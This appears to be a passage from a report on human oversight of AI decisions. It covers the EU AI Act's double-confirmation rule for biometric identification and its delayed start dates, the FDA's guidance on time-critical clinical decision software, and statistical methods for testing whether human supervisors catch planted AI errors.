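An additional rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently catches half of the false matches, together they reject three-quarters of them. If each also wrongly rejects 3% of the true matches, together they reject about 6% of those. Two people looking at the same misleading photograph are unlikely to make fully independent judgments, so the real protection will be smaller.

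These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* adds that products under the EU's machinery law are now outside the direct scope of the Act, although the Commission can add AI requirements to that law.

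The standards matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. If the standards require only a stop button and a warning about automation bias, companies will have little reason to find out whether their supervisors catch any errors.

#### The FDA on urgent decisions

Under US federal law, decision-support software for health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for such a review. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

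Hospitals can still use software for urgent decisions, but it counts as a device, so the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. This makes sense under the veto formula because a professional who has no time to catch an error offers little protection, so the regulator has to examine the software more closely.

For example, under the guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical data, but it intends to oversee the same tool if it predicts an event within 24 hours. The FDA makes a similar distinction between advice on chronic back pain and advice on acute back pain after an injury.

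Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance doesn't define "time-critical". A warning about the next three days might or might not qualify. A workable definition could be that a decision is time-critical if more than, say, 5% of the intended users couldn't review the basis for the recommendation within the time budget. Developers could test that, and a clearer display might mean that a product no longer counts as time-critical. The FDA already advises showing the most important information first to avoid overload, and says that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion.

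The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper would rate their risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). Neither scale measures how often a supervisor would catch a wrong output. The paper proposes no change in policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), so the FDA could still add such a measure.

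### Testing whether supervisors can do the job

A developer who relies on human supervision assumes that people will detect a certain share of the AI's errors and respond within a certain time. The developer can test both assumptions by planting errors. Like any validation test, this one needs realistic conditions. It should include both obvious and convincing errors, as joint activity testing does, and also correct outputs, so that people can't score perfectly by rejecting everything.

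If a developer plants 100 errors, supervisors must catch at least 69 for the developer to conclude with 95% confidence that they catch more than 60% of errors. A team whose true detection rate is 70% would pass only about 63% of the time, so a developer who expects a narrow pass should plant more errors. The errors should also be spread over many people, because testing only five nurses provides much less information about the rest of the hospital than about those five.

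To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of responses meet the deadline, the developer needs 59 tests with no late responses, or 93 with one. Showing with the same confidence that at least 99% meet it takes 299 tests with none late. When a person can veto the AI's decision, the simplest measure is the share of planted errors that people stop before the deadline, which covers both noticing the error and acting on it.

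A laboratory test can rule a design out, but a pass isn't enough to approve it, because people are more alert in a test full of errors than they are at work. The developer should also plant occasional errors in ordinary work over several months, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect, and check whether the detection rate drops.

The developer should repeat the test after any major change to the AI system, because a new version may make fewer errors that are harder to spot. If supervisors no longer reach the break-even detection rate, the organisation can make more actions reversible, send them fewer and riskier cases, or give them more time to respond. If none of these works, it should drop the approval step and either limit what the AI system may do or assign the reviewers to appeals and audits.
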